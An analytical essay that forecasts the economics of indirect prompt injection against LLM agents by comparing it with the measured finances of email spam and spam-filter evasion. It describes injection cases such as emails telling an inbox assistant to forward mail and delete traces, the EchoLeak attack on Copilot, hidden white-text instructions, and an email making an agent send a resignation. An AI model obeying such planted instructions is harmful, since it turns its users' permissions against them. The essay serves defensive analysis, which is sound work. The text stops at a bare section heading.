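# Forecasting the economics of prompt injection attacks from the history of email spam

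## What is being forecast, and why spam is the comparison

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The attacker puts instructions into content that the model will read, hoping the model will follow them instead of the user's request. In the direct form, the attacker types the instructions into the chatbot. In the indirect form, the attacker plants them in material that the model picks up while working, such as a web page, an email, a shared file or the output of another program. From here on, "prompt injection" means only the indirect form, which is the one that threatens people who have done nothing wrong.

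The usual example of prompt injection is an assistant program that reads and summarises a person's inbox every morning. A stranger sends an email containing instructions for the assistant to forward some recent emails to the stranger's address and then delete the traces. The inbox's owner never asked for this, but by default nothing stops the assistant from following instructions it finds in an email. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) described this case in *Prompt injection* after seeing a home-made voice assistant that could search its owner's mail and send replies. More than two years later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) used almost the same example, with tax documents, to explain what could go wrong with the company's own browser agent.

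These programs are vulnerable because they join a developer's instruction ("translate the following into French") to whatever text arrives from outside, and the model receives both as one run of words. Databases once had a similar fault, which attackers exploited through SQL injection, and developers fixed it by sending the command and the data separately. codingwithroby draws this parallel in *Prompt Injection Is the Input Bug of the Agent Era* but notes that a language model has no separate channel for data. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned, as Malwarebytes (2025) reported, that prompt injection may never get a comparable fix. Such a fix would make an economic forecast unnecessary, because developers would install it and the attack would mostly die out.

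### Agents and unattended pipelines

An agent is a language model that takes actions through tools such as email, a browser, code or payments. O'Reilly's *Beyond prompt injection* calls a chatbot that only talks "a contained risk". Fooling one produces a silly answer, but an attacker who fools an agent can do whatever the agent's permissions allow. *AI Injection Attacks* (text/plain, 2025), by a browser security engineer, calls the fooled agent a "confused deputy", an older term for a program that uses its authority for the wrong party.

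Many agents ask before they do anything consequential, but an unattended pipeline feeds outside content to an agent and lets it act without a person checking each step. The simplest example is email triage, where the agent sorts, labels and sometimes answers mail as it arrives. In web research, an agent takes a question and reads pages that its user will never look at. In software projects that accept bug reports from strangers on sites such as GitHub, a coding agent may read a report and start changing the code.

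A prompt injection attack can work without anyone watching, as researchers at Aim Labs showed in mid-2025 when they disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to the security company Sysdig, the attacker sent an ordinary email that the recipient never opened. Copilot read it during background processing, and a later, unrelated question from the user triggered the leak.

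OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* advises people not to tell an agent to review their emails and "take whatever action is needed", because such a broad instruction makes it easier for hidden instructions to take effect. An email triage pipeline in effect gives an agent that same broad instruction continuously. People also give coding agents more freedom because it is convenient. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for its coding agent, Claude Code, on several subscription plans (Willison, 2026). In this mode, Claude Code takes many steps without asking.

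### The vocabulary of spam

Email spam is unsolicited mail sent in bulk, usually for profit. Much of it has come from botnets, networks of infected computers under one operator's control. Mail providers use filters to check each message and divert suspicious ones before the recipient sees them. The main reason to start the forecast from spam is that it grew into a business big enough for researchers to study its finances. Other online crimes resemble prompt injection about as closely, but few have such good financial data.

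A handful of terms carry over from one to the other. An attempt is one piece of attack content that someone sends or posts, whether or not any agent reads it. An exposure is one occasion on which an agent does read it. The conversion rate is the share of attempts (or, where stated, of exposures) that end in the act the attacker wanted, which for spam is typically a purchase and for injection might be a payment or a forwarded document. The payoff is the money the attacker keeps from one success. Then

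expected profit per attempt = (conversion rate × payoff) − cost per attempt

and the attacker breaks even when the conversion rate equals the cost per attempt divided by the payoff. Below that break-even conversion rate, the attacker loses money.

As a hypothetical example, if an attempt costs a hundredth of a cent and a success brings in $50, the attacker breaks even at one success in 500,000 attempts. An attack that fails 99.99% of the time would then bring in fifty times what it cost. Even a very high failure rate is therefore little evidence, on its own, that the attacks will stop.

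### Push and pull

Email is push delivery because the sender chooses the recipients and sends them the message without being asked. A web page is pull delivery because a reader has to visit it. Spam in the ordinary sense is nearly all push. Prompt injection uses both, and the attacker's costs and revenue differ between them.

On the push side, *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2024) describes "active" injections, which the attacker sends to a chosen system, such as a customer-service mailbox where a model reads and answers the mail. An early, milder example on the pull side came from Mark Riedl, an academic, who added a line of white text on a white background to his own profile page, asking Bing to mention that he was a time travel expert. Willison reports that Bing did so.

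With push delivery one attempt buys roughly one exposure at most, and the bill rises with every message. With pull delivery one attempt may buy no exposures or a great many. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) gives an extreme case, a simulation in which trading agents read a news feed and an attacker slips in one false item. Posting costs next to nothing. Each agent that reads a falsely cheerful item places about $16,000 of orders, so the total grows with the number of agents on the feed while the attacker's cost stays put. (The orders are not the payoff. The paper puts the attacker's profit from trading ahead of them at about $10 per agent, and it did not measure that figure.)

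The pull attacker has to spend money or effort on being found. SecurityWeek describes two campaigns identified by the security firm Zscaler. In one, the attacker stuffed a site with keywords about a fake Python module, so that agents looking for help with installing software would find the site and its instructions to make a payment. The other promoted a cryptocurrency platform that impersonated a real one, DeBank. An attacker can also reach the readers of reputable sites by posting in their comments and forums.

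Search companies already use the word "spam" for tricks that raise a page's ranking. Google's spam policies for web search list white text on a white background as an abuse, and they now also cover attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers in search. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates the wording on AI answers to May 2026 and stresses that it extended existing rules without adding new ones.

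### Who has made the comparison

Few people have explicitly compared prompt injection with email spam. They have mostly compared it with practices related to spam. In 2023 Willison expected a trade in "LLM-optimization", with product pages carrying hidden text that asks language models for a flattering comparison. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted his email and search examples that same month under the title *The game theory of prompt injections*, but included no game-theoretic analysis.

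A commercial trade in prompt injection existed by early 2026. *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) reports that Microsoft's security researchers examined 60 days of links in email traffic and found 31 companies trying to plant lasting recommendations in AI assistants, usually through a button that offered to summarise a page. These are borderline cases of indirect injection because a user has to click the button. But the companies were real businesses with a commercial motive, and free tools made the method about as easy as installing a plugin. Microsoft compared the practice to adware and search-result poisoning.

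OpenAI compares prompt injection to phishing and scams. Google's security staff describe work that sounds more like running a spam filter. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that injection can't be solved once and for all, and describes a cycle of collecting new attacks, generating variants and retraining the detectors on them. The developer Donn Felker makes the spam comparison explicitly in *I built a prompt injection guard*. He built a classifier to catch injections, gave up on it, and concluded that he had been playing a game that spam filters "have been losing for decades". That seems too harsh, because spam filters made email usable even though they never ended spam. A forecast has to treat those two results separately.

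Spam and prompt injection already overlap in phishing emails. Phishers have begun to hide harmless text in their emails, in type too small for a person to see, so that an AI-based filter will classify the whole message as harmless. Sublime Security's *Prompt injection attacks don’t look like what you’re seeing in social media* shows one attacker copying in a newsletter that had already got past the filters. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI* mentions an entire romance novel. A researcher whom IT Brew interviewed had seen a few dozen cases in a week and had not seen the trick work. This padding contains no instructions, so strictly it is an old spam technique aimed at AI filters rather than prompt injection.

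Prompt injection is comparable to spam because both are automated, cost very little per attempt, aim mostly at money and face filters. The profit motive matters most, because without it there would be no profit or loss to forecast. Google, reporting on a scan of the public web in 2026, says that attackers tend to weigh costs against benefits. It expects the benefits to rise as agents become more valuable targets, and the costs to fall as attacks are automated. The comparison does not apply well to pranksters and spies, so the history of spam is of little use in forecasting what they will do.

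Of the serious objections to the comparison with spam, Willison's is the most likely to break it. He wrote in 2023 that filters that work 95% of the time are easy to come by, and that the remaining 5% is the whole problem because a determined attacker will find it. Willison (2025) said the same of 99%, and pointed out that the proper fix for SQL injection works every time. Whether he is right depends on what attackers can learn about the filter. If they send attempts without testing them, a filter that stops 95% at random makes each success cost twenty times as much, which could ruin a spammer. An attacker who can test messages against the filter beforehand sends only the ones that pass, and pays for the testing once. Spammers could do some of this testing too, so the history of spam is still some help.

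The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to the comparison with scams because people can learn to spot a scam, whereas only the vendor can fix the agent. This objection applies less to spam, since mail providers did much of the filtering rather than leaving it to users. Malware is a rival comparison. Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* describes an infected email assistant that forwards the malicious message to all its owner's contacts, whose assistants may then do the same. If attacks spread this way, the attacker's spending would no longer limit their number, and cost per attempt would be nearly meaningless.

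### Three things that can grow

A warning that injection attacks "will grow" could refer to the number of attempts, to their sophistication or to the losses they cause. The number of attempts is a count of what people send and post. Sophistication is the skill and effort that go into a single attempt. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recalls early attacks as simple as editing a Wikipedia article to include direct orders to visiting agents, and sets beside them an email from 2025 that poses as a routine follow-up on a company restructuring. In testing with one particular user request, that email worked half the time. Losses are what the victims end up without, and roughly

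losses = attempts × conversion rate × damage per success

These quantities can change independently. Google's scan found malicious pages becoming more common while remaining crude. Attacks can also become more sophisticated in the laboratory without becoming more common. OpenAI trained a model to search for attacks on its browser agent, and it found an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. The result is awful for the victim but earns the attacker nothing, so an attacker seeking profit would have no reason to try it again.

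Attempts can rise because defences have improved. If a filter halves the conversion rate, a sender who wants the same gross income has to send twice as many messages, and anyone who counts only attempts will wrongly conclude that the filter failed.

A forecast based on the spam record therefore has to start with the attacker's finances, using what spammers actually spent and earned. It also has to account for how spammers responded when filters and shutdowns hurt them, because injection attackers will presumably adapt as well. The next step is to count the attacks people are making today and estimate what a typical one costs. The spam figures then need correcting, since an AI agent, unlike an inbox, can pay an invoice, and one trick may work on every copy of the same model. These steps are all needed to project the volume and sophistication of attacks and to compare the cost levers, which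 are the measures defenders can use to raise an attacker's costs, lower the chance of success or shrink the payoff.

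## Working out what a spammer spent and earned

A spammer's accounts fit into one formula. Suppose the spammer sends N messages at a cost of c each, and also pays a fixed cost F for things such as software, whose price does not depend on volume. Mail servers accept a share d of the messages. Of those, a share f gets past the spam filter into an inbox, and of the messages in inboxes a share a leads to the act the spammer wants, usually a purchase. Each purchase brings in V, the payoff. Then

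profit = N × (d × f × a × V − c) − F

The product d × f × a is the conversion rate per attempt. Setting profit to zero and rearranging gives the rate at which the spammer breaks even:

break-even conversion rate = c/V + F/(N × V)

The c/V term is the cost per attempt divided by the payoff, as before. The other term covers the fixed cost and shrinks as N grows, so someone who sends billions of messages can almost ignore it. When the conversion rate is above c/V, every extra message adds to profit, so Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) remark in *Spamalytics* that a spammer will probably earn most by sending as much as possible. The formula slightly overstates the spammer's profit because it treats the conversion rate as constant, when a person who has ignored ten advertisements for the same pills will probably ignore the eleventh.

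Two of the terms were fairly easy to find. Spam-sending services advertised their prices, which gives c, and online pharmacies advertised the commissions they paid, which gives V. The conversion rate was harder to find because it depends on how hundreds of millions of people respond to spam. Until 2008 the best-known figure came from a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of Howard Carmack, the "Buffalo Spammer", who had made about one sale for every 2,800 messages advertising a herbal stimulant. Other researchers had guessed that a spammer could stay profitable with one response per million messages.

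### Inside the Storm botnet

To measure the rate, Kanich and colleagues infiltrated a working botnet called Storm. Infected computers called workers sent the spam, and others called proxies relayed messages between the workers and the few master servers that issued orders. In March 2008 the researchers infected eight of their own machines, which became proxies. Orders to many of the workers then passed through these machines, and a program replaced the links in the spam with links to websites the researchers had built.

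One of these sites was a near-exact copy of the pharmacy that Storm was advertising. Visitors could browse and fill a shopping cart, but they got an error page when they clicked to check out, so the site never collected names or card numbers. The researchers counted each attempt to check out as a sale. They sent no extra spam to the public, since Storm would have sent the same messages to the same people anyway.

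Another site imitated Storm's way of recruiting new machines, telling people that a friend had sent them an electronic postcard and that they needed software to open it. The researchers' software was harmless and only reported back that someone had run it.

| Stage | Pharmacy emails | Postcard (malware) emails |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 347.6 million | 83.7 million |
| Reached a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million |
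| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 |
| Purchase attempts, or machines that ran the software | 28 | 316 |
| Attempts per success | 12.4 million | 265,000 |

Automated crawlers, such as those that security researchers use to inspect suspicious sites, made most of the requests to the copied pharmacy. The count of visits excludes them, and no crawler got as far as a purchase.

The inbox stage is missing from the table because the researchers could not see which filter, if any, protected each address. In their test accounts, about one pharmacy email in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, one in 58,000 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at their own department let through about one in 760.

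These figures are hard to reconcile with the number of visits, which was one for every 33,000 emails. If every mailbox had been as well protected as Gmail's, nearly half of the messages that reached an inbox would have produced a visit (calculated here), far more often than people click on spam. Most of the visitors must have had weaker filters, unless many were following links from their junk folders. The delivery records support the first explanation, since many small mail domains seemed to have no effective defence. So the average value of f hides a difference between the big providers, which had already cut off nearly all of the spammer's income from their users, and the remaining mailboxes, whose users funded the campaign.

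The 28 shopping carts, all but one for male-enhancement products, came to $2,731.88 over 26 days. That is $7.86 of revenue per million emails attempted. At the time, hiring someone else to send spam cost a little under $80 per million emails. At that price, the campaign would have cost about $28,000 and brought in less than $3,000.

The spammer would not have kept all of the revenue. Storm advertised for an affiliate programme, a business that runs the pharmacy's website, takes the card payments, ships the pills and pays a commission to whoever brought in the customer. If the commission was half the sale price, the sender earned $3.93 per million emails. Kanich and colleagues concluded that hiring someone else to send the spam would have made sense only at about a twentieth of the retail price for that service.

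### Why anyone kept sending

Storm kept sending pharmacy spam, so the spam was presumably profitable. The researchers' explanation is that the botnet's owners were advertising the pharmacy themselves and did not have to pay anyone to send the emails. The pharmacy emails and the postcard emails went to nearly the same mix of mail domains, and both used addresses that Storm had copied from the hard drives of infected machines. Storm's smaller campaigns went to a different mix of domains and did not use the copied addresses, which suggests that they were sent for outside customers.

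For a botnet's owner, most of the cost moves from c to F. The researchers guessed that running Storm cost about as much as employing two or three good programmers. At that cost, an owner who sent enough spam could profit from a conversion rate at which a paying customer would have lost money.

The measured rate could be wrong in several ways. Because 28 purchases is a small sample, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 40, or $5 to $11 of revenue per million emails (calculated here, assuming that purchases are independent). The researchers also made the mistake of keeping their web addresses for much longer than real spammers do, so blacklists probably blocked visitors and sales that Storm's owners would have got. Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, admits in ;login:'s *Interview with Stefan Savage* (2011) that they had not realised how quickly spammers discard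 addresses to stay ahead of blacklists. On the other hand, some of the 28 buyers would have changed their minds or had their cards refused, which would lower the rate. The measured rate would have to be too low by a factor of about 20 for the retail price to be affordable, and none of these problems looks that large.

The researchers call the result a single data point and warn strongly against using their conversion rates to justify assumptions about anything else. A forecast for prompt injection can borrow the form of the accounts and the method of filling them in, but it should not use the rate of one sale per 12.4 million emails to estimate how often an agent will follow a planted instruction.

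Success rates varied widely even within one botnet. The postcard emails succeeded about 47 times as often as the pharmacy emails, and a second malware campaign, timed for April Fool's Day, did slightly better than the postcards, with 225 successes in 40.1 million attempts. Almost all of the difference between the postcard and pharmacy emails came after people visited the site. The emails drew visitors at broadly similar rates, but about one postcard visitor in 12 ran the free program, while only one pharmacy visitor in 376 tried to buy the pills, a much larger request at $100.

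### What sending cost: the Cutwail records

The records of another botnet, Cutwail, give a better view of costs. Its operators rented it out to other spammers and kept detailed statistics on every infected machine. *The Underground Economy of Spam* describes how Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues traced its command servers in August 2010 and asked the hosting companies to shut them down. More than 20 went offline, and the researchers obtained the contents of 16. They believe these were between half and two-thirds of the command servers then in use.

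Cutwail's servers had logged 1.7 trillion delivery attempts since June 2009, or well over 3 billion a day, according to Virus Bulletin's *Cutwail botnet sent 1.7 trillion spam messages* (2011). Mail servers accepted 517 billion of them, or 30.3%, compared with 23.8% for Storm. Nonexistent addresses caused over half of the failures, and blacklists caused another 17%. A good address list was therefore worth paying for, and the most successful customers had lists of valid addresses that no other customer was using.

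Prices came from Spamdot.biz, a private forum where established spammers traded with one another. Stone-Gross and colleagues had a complete copy. Because the moderators expelled cheats, the researchers think that the advertised prices were real ones:

- A million email addresses cost $25 to $50, with discounts for bulk.
- Infected machines cost about $13 per thousand in Asia, $35 in Europe and $125 in the United States.
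- Sending cost $100 to $500 per million emails when a customer paid by volume.
- A botnet able to send 100 million emails a day rented for $10,000 a month.

The last two prices are for much the same service, but paying by volume costs 30 to 150 times as much per email as renting at full capacity. A renter who used the full capacity for 30 days would send 3 billion emails, at $3.33 per million (calculated here).

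Part of the gap may exist because the rent didn't cover everything a customer needed. In *The Tricks of the Trade*, Iedemska, Stringhini and colleagues studied 24 of Cutwail's command-server installations and found that customers typically bought infected machines separately and then had to connect them to the rented server. Customers also needed skill. The software's manual included pages of mathematics on planning a campaign, but Iedemska and colleagues found that much of it was wrong. The most successful customers bought most of their machines in countries such as India, where they were cheap, and ignored the common belief that American machines sent faster.

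Cutwail had about 121,000 machines online on an average day, and spammers on the forum complained that a botnet could lose half its machines in a day. Replacing half of Cutwail's machines every day at the forum's prices would have cost between $800 and $7,600. Mail servers accepted about 3.3 billion of its emails a day over the same weeks, so replacements would have cost between about 24 cents and $2.30 per million accepted emails (calculated here). The owner of a botnet could therefore send email for a few dollars per million even with a heavy rate of loss, which fits the explanation that Kanich and colleagues gave for Storm.

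Costs also varied widely between customers. One customer sent 342,000 emails a day from each active machine, while another sent fewer than 2,600. Stone-Gross and colleagues attribute much of this difference to how the customers divided up the work. The less efficient customer split its address lists into small portions among a huge number of machines, most of which sat idle after finishing their share.

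The researchers estimate that Cutwail's operators made a profit of $1.7 million to $4.2 million in a little over a year, depending on how large the discounts were. Charging $3.33 per million for the 517 billion accepted emails would give the lower figure, so the estimate looks like volume multiplied by a list price rather than a record of money received. At the retail price of $100 per million, the same emails would have brought in over $50 million. If the estimate is even roughly right, hardly any of Cutwail's output sold at that price.

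The forum's prices can also be used to value Storm's postcard emails. Those emails infected about 3.8 machines per million attempts. At $13 to $125 per thousand machines, the machines from a million attempts would have sold for between 5 and 47 cents (calculated here). The pharmacy emails had a far worse conversion rate but earned $7.86 per million before commission, so a conversion rate is no guide to income unless the payoff is also known. Storm's owners still had a good reason to send postcards, because they needed new machines to replace the ones they lost.

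### Counting orders from outside

Some of the researchers from the Storm experiment later found a way to measure sales without access to a botnet. Online shops usually number their orders in sequence. If someone buys a packet of pills and gets order number 1,000, then buys another a week later and gets 1,500, other customers must have placed 499 orders in between. In *Show Me the Money*, Kanich, Weaver and colleagues made 202 such purchases from ten affiliate programmes, seven selling medicines and three selling counterfeit software.

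The method fails if a shop skips order numbers or bases them on the clock, so the researchers tested for this by placing pairs of orders a few seconds apart. Nearly all of the pairs got consecutive numbers. One programme, RX-Promotion, counted in twos, so they halved its total. They also found a forum where GlavMed's affiliates complained about unpaid commissions and quoted the order numbers, which gave them 122 more data points going back to 2008.

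By early 2011 the seven pharmacies were taking more than 82,000 orders a month between them, and the software shops more than 37,000. These are upper limits, because a shop assigns the order number before it knows whether the card will work.

To convert orders into revenue, Kanich and colleagues had to guess the average price. They tried three estimates, and the one based on product popularity gives monthly revenue of $2.4 million for the largest pharmacy programme, EvaPharmacy, and $1 million for GlavMed. The total for all ten programmes is $9.8 million a month, or about $118 million a year, of which the pharmacies took $71 million (calculated here). Not all of this revenue came from email, because the programmes also paid people who manipulated search results or posted advertisements in forums.

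The researchers could check their estimate for RX-Promotion because someone had leaked its payment processor's accounts. The programme took in $609,000 over 27 days in the summer of 2010, or $58 per order, and they had estimated $57. They suspect that their figures for the order count and the price were both somewhat off and that the errors partly cancelled out.

The leaked accounts also show that refunds and disputed charges took about 10% of revenue, and card processing another 8.5%. Affiliates got roughly 40% of the income from successful orders. That left $270,000, or 44% of the original revenue, for pills, postage, staff and any profit for the owners.

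### The leaked ledgers

Much more detailed records came out of a feud between the owners of GlavMed and RX-Promotion. People on each side, or sympathetic to it, obtained the other's data and passed it around. Some of it reached the journalist Brian Krebs, who gave the databases to the researchers and became a co-author of their paper, as he explains on his blog (Krebs 2012, *PharmaLeaks*). The records used by McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues in *PharmaLeaks* covered $185 million of sales. The researchers had good reason to think the records were genuine, because every test purchase they had made from these programmes in earlier studies appeared in them with the right details.

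The most useful ledger for working out a spammer's accounts comes from SpamIt, GlavMed's sister programme for affiliates who advertised by email. Between June 2007 and April 2010, SpamIt billed about 704,000 orders worth $92 million. The average successful order was $135 and commissions in these programmes ran from 30% to 40%, so the spammer earned about $40 to $54 per sale (calculated here).

Repeat orders made up 38% of SpamIt's revenue, so customers spent about 60 cents on later orders for every dollar they spent on a first purchase. If Storm's customers were as loyal as SpamIt's, counting later orders would raise Storm's $7.86 per million to nearly $13 (calculated here). McCoy and colleagues take the repeat business as evidence that most buyers received something and were reasonably happy with it, contrary to the common view that these pharmacies simply took people's money.

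SpamIt's $92 million in sales averages $190,000 for each of its 484 affiliates. At the usual commission, each would have earned $57,000 to $76,000 over nearly three years, before the cost of sending the spam (calculated here). The average is misleading, though, because income was very unequal, and a typical affiliate most likely earned very little. McCoy and colleagues found individual advertisers across the programmes who had generated more than $10 million in sales, and the affiliates included the operators of several of the best-known botnets.

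The researchers could also use the ledgers to test the order-number method. It had overstated completed orders because some customers abandoned their carts or had their cards refused, and the programmes' fraud checks removed other orders. True turnover was 8% to 35% lower than the method predicted. But real orders were larger than the $100 assumed in one of the researchers' estimates, and the revenue calculated at that price was within 13% of the actual figure for both GlavMed and SpamIt.

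### Break-even rates

The economists Justin Rao and David Reiley drew on this research in *The Economics of Spam* (2012). They estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertised together grossed about $200 million a year worldwide, a small fraction of what spam cost everyone else. That is reasonably close to the $118 million for ten large programmes.

Rao and Reiley also compared the conversion rates that spam and other advertising media need to break even. The rate for spam depends on the price of sending, and their paper uses two conflicting prices. One is $30 for 5 million messages, or $6 per million, and the other is $33 per million.

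Neither price matches the Cutwail rental price of $3.33. The higher is almost exactly ten times as much, which looks like a misplaced decimal point, and the lower is nearly double. The table below applies the break-even test to these prices and the retail ones. It assumes a payoff of $50, in line with SpamIt's commissions, and ignores fixed costs.

| Way of reaching people | Price per million messages | Sales needed per 100 million messages (calculated here) |
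|---|---|---|
| Postal direct mail | $250,000–$1,000,000 | 500,000–2,000,000 |
| Spam by volume, Spamdot.biz | $100–$500 | 200–1,000 |
| Spam by volume, 2008 | $80 | 160 |
| Rao and Reiley's higher price | $33 | 66 |
| Rao and Reiley's lower price | $6 | 12 |
| Renting Cutwail at full capacity | $3.33 | 7 |

Storm's pharmacy campaign made 8 sales per 100 million emails. It would have lost money at every spam price in the table except the last, where it could have made a small profit, depending on the commission. At that price and with the campaign's actual revenue, a renter on a 50% commission would have made 60 cents per million emails, and one on 40% would have lost 19 cents. A misplaced decimal point in the price of sending is enough to change the estimate from a small profit to a heavy loss.

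The margin in direct mail is not much wider. Kanich and colleagues quote a typical response rate of 2.15%, which at a payoff of $50 per response only just covers the most expensive mailings. But the sender of a paper catalogue needs one person in every 50 or 200 to respond, and so has a reason to leave out people who never will, while a renter of Cutwail needed only one in 15 million and had almost no reason to leave anyone out.

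A thin margin also makes a spammer easier to hurt. At half the conversion rate, Storm's campaign would have broken even only if sending a million emails cost less than $2. Kanich and colleagues found this encouraging because it meant spammers had to watch the details of their campaigns closely and might not survive a new defence.

### "Millions and millions of dollars every day"

The measured revenues are far smaller than the figures quoted at the time. In 2008 Joshua Corman of IBM said that Storm's spam alone was earning "millions and millions of dollars every day", and another report of an IBM interview gave a figure of close to $2 million a day. Kanich and colleagues estimated that their proxies had handled about 1.5% of the botnet. Scaling up from that share, they got $7,000 a day for the pharmacy campaign, or $9,500 on active days, and about $3.5 million for a full year.

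Corman might have been counting Storm's other activities, but the email volume required is enough to make the claim hard to believe for pharmacy spam. At $7.86 per million emails, earning $2 million a day would have taken about 254 billion emails a day (calculated here). Estimates from the same period put worldwide spam at a little over 120 billion a day. Three years later, the ten programmes in the order-number study took in a total of about $330,000 a day, and they paid thousands of affiliates who used every kind of advertising.

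Kanich and colleagues, in the order-number study, describe how estimates of cybercrime revenue grew when nobody had any data. In 2005 a consultant to the US Treasury claimed that cybercrime earned more than the drug trade, then over $100 billion a year. In 2009 the chief security officer of AT&T told Congress that it earned more than $1 trillion, which the researchers put at almost twice the GDP of Germany. A smaller group of sceptics argued that many online crimes hardly paid, but they had no measurements either. Claims about losses from prompt injection are likely to grow in the same way as long as nobody can see the attackers' accounts.

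### Which numbers to trust

Delivery, d, is the best-measured term in the formula. The delivery rates in two large botnets' internal records are both between 24% and 30%. The payoff is almost as well measured, at least for medicines, because of the ledgers.

The overall conversion rate rests mainly on the 28 purchases, but it can be roughly checked against SpamIt's ledger. The programme billed about 670 orders a day. McCoy and colleagues report that GlavMed, SpamIt and RX-Promotion together featured in over a third of all spam. If that share was 40 billion emails a day, and nearly all of the email sales went through SpamIt, there was one order for every 60 million emails (calculated here). That is a fifth of Storm's rate. The inputs come from different years and the global volume is an estimate, so the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower. But the result suggests that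 the Storm experiment did not miss a large number of sales.

Splitting that rate into f and a is mostly guesswork. No one knows how many of the emails reached an inbox, so the chance that a typical person who saw the advertisement would visit the site could have been one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand. This matters for a forecast because better filters change f and more careful readers change a, and the spam data don't show how much either could have improved.

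The cost of sending spam is also poorly known, even though people advertised the service openly. Prices run from $3.33 to $500 per million messages, and no study includes a receipt. Botnet owners, who sent much of the spam, paid the wages of a few programmers instead of a price per message, and the researchers could not identify the labour market those programmers worked in.

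## How spammers responded to filters and shutdowns

A spammer earns on average d × f × a × V − c per message, where d is the chance of delivery, f is the chance of getting past the filter, a is the chance that the reader responds, V is the payoff, and c is the cost of sending. Defenders have spent thirty years working to lower d and f or raise c. Spammers have mostly responded by finding cheaper ways to send or new ways past the filter.

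### Relays, blacklists and botnets

In the mid-1990s, sending spam cost almost nothing because other people paid for it. Many mail servers were open relays, which forwarded mail from anyone to anyone. A spammer with bulk-mail software costing about $100 could give a stranger's server one copy of a message and a long list of recipients, and the server would send the message to all of them. Few sites had filters, so d and f were both high.

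Administrators closed their relays and began to share blacklists of the internet addresses that spam came from. A receiving server looks up the sender's address and, if it is listed, refuses the connection without examining the message. Blacklisting cut d at very little cost to the defender.

From about 2003, botnets pushed d back up. A spammer with thousands of infected home computers had thousands of IP addresses and could switch to another when one was blacklisted. Sending also stayed cheap because the computers' owners paid for the electricity and the connection, as the relays' owners had. Google's *1 billion messages not served* (2007) reports that spam rose by more than 163% after botnets surged in September 2006.

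Botnet operators also used the blacklists. *Master of Puppets* (Saito and Stringhini, 2015) examined the source code of Cutwail, the botnet that rented for $10,000 a month. Each infected machine regularly checked whether its address was on the public lists, and the command server gave no work to machines that were listed. The spammer still had to replace blacklisted machines, but at the forum's prices each replacement cost between 1 and 13 cents.

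### Filters that count words

The programmer Paul Graham popularised word-based statistical filters in a 2002 essay, *A Plan for Spam*. The user supplies a pile of spam and a pile of wanted mail, and the program counts how often each word appears in each pile. In the standard version, known as naive Bayes, a new message then gets the score

score = log(spam ÷ wanted mail) + sum over its words of log(word's frequency in spam ÷ word's frequency in wanted mail)

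where the first term compares the amounts of the two kinds of mail. The filter blocks anything that scores above a threshold. "Viagra" adds to the score, and a colleague's name subtracts from it. Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked none of his wanted mail. If everyone had filtered that well, f would have fallen to 0.005 and each sale would have taken 200 times as many messages as with no filter.

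The formula also shows how to get past the filter. Misspelling "viagra" keeps the word from raising the score, because the program has no record of the new spelling. Including a paragraph copied from a novel adds words that lower the score. Putting the whole advertisement in an image leaves almost no words to count.

These tricks raise f, but misspellings lower a, because they make an advertisement look less trustworthy. Images raise c, because they make each message many times larger, so each machine sends fewer per hour. Misspellings also stop working quickly. Once users have reported a few examples, "v1agra" is stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling, because hardly anyone but spammers writes it.

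Cutwail automated much of this work. Its software varied the sender, subject and body of every email, drawing on a dictionary of 71,377 entries for names and domains. Each command server also ran its own copy of SpamAssassin, a free and widely used filter, and spammers adjusted a template until it passed. Willison worries about this kind of advance testing.

But Storm's poor results at Gmail suggest that testing spam on a public filter has limits. A large provider can use the sender's history and complaints from millions of users, which a spammer can't copy and test against.

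### What it costs to get one message through

Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and colleagues modeled this contest as a game in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). Each change to a message has a cost to the spammer, and each spam that gets past the filter has a value. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the message's score below the filter's threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than the message is worth.

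For example, suppose a message scores six points above the threshold and each innocent word takes off half a point, so the spammer needs 12 words. If a message that passes is worth 20 units and each added word reduces the spammer's gain by one unit, perhaps because padding puts readers off, the spammer still gains eight units. If the defender lowers the threshold by seven points, the spammer needs 26 words, which would take away more than the message is worth, and gives up. But a lower threshold also blocks more wanted mail, which limits how far the defender can lower it.

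Dalvi and colleagues also worked out a better response for the defender, in which the filter calculates which innocent-looking messages a spammer could easily have made from spam and treats those as more likely to be spam. In their tests, this did far better than an ordinary filter. Their analysis assumes that each side knows the other's methods and costs, which real spammers and mail providers don't.

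Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek dropped that assumption in *Adversarial Learning* (2005). Their attacker knows little about the filter but can send it test messages and see which ones pass. They proved that if the filter adds up word scores and the attacker minds every word change equally, a manageable number of tests will find a message that passes with at most twice as many word changes as necessary.

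Their companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how much testing helps an attacker. An attacker with no feedback could get half of the blocked spam past the filters by adding 150 words or fewer to each message. With test messages, 30 words were enough. Hiding the filter's verdicts therefore forced attackers to add about five times as many words, but did not prevent evasion.

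These models calculate the cost of evasion for each message separately, but a spammer can reuse a template. If it costs E to find a template that passes the filter, and the spammer sends n copies before defenders block it, evasion adds E/n to the cost of each copy. If E is $50, evasion adds $5 per million emails when the spammer sends 10 million copies, and $50 per million when the spammer sends 1 million. Storm's pharmacy campaign earned its sender about $4 per million emails. A defender who updates the filter quickly can therefore make a low-margin campaign unprofitable, even if every new template gets through at first.

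### CAPTCHAs and the price of a human solver

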